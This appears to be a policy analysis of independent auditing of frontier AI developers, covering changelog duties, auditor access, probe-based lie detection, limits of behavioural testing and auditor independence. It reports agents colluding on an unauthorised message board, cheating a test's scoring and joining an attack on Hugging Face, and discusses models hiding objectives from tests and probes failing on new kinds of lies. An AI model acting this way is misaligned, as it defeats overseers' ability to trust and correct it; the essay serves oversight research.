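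The auditor's report should list each case that failed the test, the number of cases checked, and any evidence the company withheld. California will require audit reports to cover scope, results, supporting documentation and remedies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Following up on an audit failure takes longer than correcting the document. Anthropic could add a missing changelog entry in an hour, but the auditor would also need to find out why it was missing and test the next revision. The auditor should also check that the framework still contains the commitment, because a developer can resolve a failure by deleting the commitment.

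An auditor could do all this perfectly and learn nothing about whether Anthropic's models are safe. Critics reasonably worry that compliance audits will only certify paperwork. Promises about documents are the easiest to test, so an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to concentrate on them. A law could counter this by requiring auditors to spend most of their time on decisions where the developer has something to lose, such as releases, or exceptions that managers granted under a deadline. The auditor would follow the same steps but could find failures of conduct, such as staff skipping a promised safety test.

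### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires developers to give a reason for revising their frameworks. Zhu proposes that they also have to identify each change to a commitment. This would make revisions easier for auditors and the public to check.

Zhu's results suggest that the level of detail in an account of changes matters more than its format. Accounts with more separate items left fewer changes unannounced. Itemised changelogs as a group did not clearly differ from ordinary prose, but the study compared only eight revisions and could have missed a real difference. Even a marked-up copy does not show which edits are material or whether they weaken a commitment. The most useful account would therefore combine a marked-up copy with a side-by-side list of each commitment's old and new wording.

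Trade secrecy is a weak objection to a duty to list changes, since the developer has already published both versions. Making the list also takes little work for a company that knows what it edited. A developer could still try to hide a weakened promise among dozens of trivial items, or group ten changes under one heading, but anyone could catch this by comparing the versions, as long as the old ones stay public. Developers could still weaken their frameworks under this duty, but the changes would be easier to notice.

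### How much access an auditor needs

Audits of the models themselves require different evidence. Goyal and colleagues ran simulations to measure how much an auditor gains from data, computing power and access to a model's internal calculations. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do each audit task in place of a human auditor. They first gave the probe only the model's answers, then added the numerical scores behind the answers, and finally the hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of the calculation. They varied data by changing the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by changing the size of the probe.

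| Simulated audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes; more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer substituting the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | With answers alone, the probe did no better than chance |
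| Detect lies by a language model | Four open-weight language models | Access to one hidden layer | Score of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers; 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer; 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

The lie-detection score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, and layers farther from the output usually added little. In the substitution task, the layer closest to the input also helped.

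The results suggest that auditors and developers can sometimes bargain over access. In an audit of whether a model treats two groups differently, a developer that refuses to reveal the model's internals could allow more queries instead. This would not work if the auditor suspected the developer of replacing the model's answers. That matters for safety frameworks because a developer could let an auditor test a better-behaved model than the one its own staff use.

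The study's audits were simulations. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the researchers knew the correct answers, which a real auditor would not. The study therefore supports giving auditors the access their question requires, but it cannot show how much access a framework audit needs. It also did not vary access to documents and logs, which the changelog audit would depend on entirely.

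Developers resist giving auditors access partly because it could expose trade secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details to auditors or regulators in confidence. An auditor might ask how long internal models work without human direction, or what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. In one such arrangement, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

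Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator or auditor may find a developer's internal practices concerning even if they are kept confidential from the public. A developer may therefore cite trade secrets when it is really worried about what the audit will find. One safeguard would be to let the auditor see the disputed material and state publicly whether it changed the audit's conclusions.

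### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Auditors may be unable to verify some claims about a model by questioning it, however many questions they ask. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model without one. If a model can recognise a test, passing it is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

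They acknowledge that their argument has limits. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, and they are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness. The problem arises when a developer or a law treats good test results as proof that a model is not deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments and concluded that the claims made under SB 53 presume deeper access than independent verifiers routinely have. They based this on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, and some evaluators have since gained much deeper access.

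To fill the gap, they propose adding evidence from inside the model. An auditor could use probes, compare the model before and after training, or alter an internal calculation to see how the output changes. They cite a study in which probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even probes this accurate would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, an auditor who checked 100,000 responses would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but would also flag 999 honest ones.

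Goyal and colleagues found a more serious weakness in probes trained on one kind of lie. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind but only 0.67 on others. For two of the models, they did no better than guessing on one of the other kinds. More training data often made the probes worse on other kinds, perhaps because they learned features specific to the original lies. An auditor can train a probe only on deception that somebody knows how to produce, so a probe could miss a model's real deception for much the same reason a behavioural test could. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

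Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that an auditor rarely needs to prove that a model has no hidden objective. SB 53 requires a developer to assess risks and follow its framework, and an auditor can check from records whether it did. A developer can also build safeguards on the assumption that its model may be deceptive, then pay people to try to defeat them. If a sandbox can contain a model that is trying hard to escape, the model's motives matter much less.

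This reply is convincing for compliance audits and for some safeguards. It is weaker once a developer gives a model wide access to its systems and relies on the model to behave well. Testers can also miss a way past the safeguards that the model later finds. An auditor should therefore certify which tests the developer ran and their results, but not that the model has no hidden objective.

### What METR could conclude about the July attack

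An audit's conclusions also depend on what the developer lets the auditor ask. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour.

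The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given tasks they could not complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement excluded the questions that matter most for a framework audit: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned remedies would work. The investigation period ended on 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it cannot show whether OpenAI followed its framework or whether the framework was adequate.

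The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, to trace the causes in training and assess the developer's remedies. METR also thought a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner, as the OpenAI investigation did.

Extra time and data improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and selected transcripts of agent activity for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set of transcripts. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent. If the investigation had ended after two days, that mistake might have reached the final report.

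The investigators still could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no cases of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The agreed scope therefore seems to have limited the findings more than the redactions did.

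METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an unpaid auditor can still need the company's goodwill to be invited back. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, suggested a legal duty to submit to investigation after serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Investigators with that power would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

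### Who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can publish

The current and planned arrangements give auditors very different powers:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor examines | Who sees the result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | Compliance with the framework | The state gets the full report; the public gets a redacted summary | The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations |
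| California's auditing laws | The company chooses and may pay, but not according to the result | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company gets the report | Courts can consider the audit, but no company has to have one |
| METR at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI brought in METR and gave it free model access, but no fee | Data from OpenAI, on seven questions | METR published; OpenAI could redact | Publicity |
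| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic chose METR, which must not depend on it financially | Most internal tools and systems | METR can publish without approval, with narrow redactions | Publicity |

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The law's best feature is that the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both offices could compare auditors and investigate any that never find a problem. They would learn more if they also repeated some of the tests, but they would need technical staff to do that.

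California has regulated auditors without requiring audits. SB 813 gives the state until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, according to the text on GovBuddy. These auditors may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on their findings. They could still have an incentive to please a developer in the hope of being hired again. A companion law, AB 1405, will ban unregistered auditors from 2029. Mondaq reports that on 18 September 2026 the governor ordered officials to bring forward some of these deadlines by about a year and raised the possibility of placing designated auditors inside AI companies.

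Companies may still want these audits, because a court hearing a claim of harm must treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive. This could encourage real scrutiny, or it could lead companies to buy the cheapest audit likely to persuade a judge. Lawmakers also weakened one protection against capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The law does let the state remove auditors who break the rules from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

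Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The commitments are voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would make independent audits compulsory.

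Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are excessive, without revealing the redacted contents. OpenAI could redact far more from METR's report on the July attack. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom, and those at the lowest of its three levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

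OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator and have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also become reluctant to criticise them. METR's right to publish without approval protects against this only if METR is willing to use it.

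A developer's internal auditors have even easier access, but they work for the managers whose decisions they check. Zhu cites research by Raji and colleagues arguing that internal audit cannot substitute for outside oversight. Internal audit can still help. For example, METR used a draft of Anthropic's internal review as evidence for its own review.

The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest limit to overcome. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it made a mistake or lost its independence, oversight of two leading developers would suffer. The wider pool of experts is also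 small, and they move between the same employers. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's SB 53 report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues), one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports.

Accounting firms could provide some of the missing staff, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its requirements. An accountant could check versions, dates, approvals and samples as well as an AI researcher could. But if accountants did the whole audit, they might confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without noticing that one of them could not detect the danger it was meant to detect.
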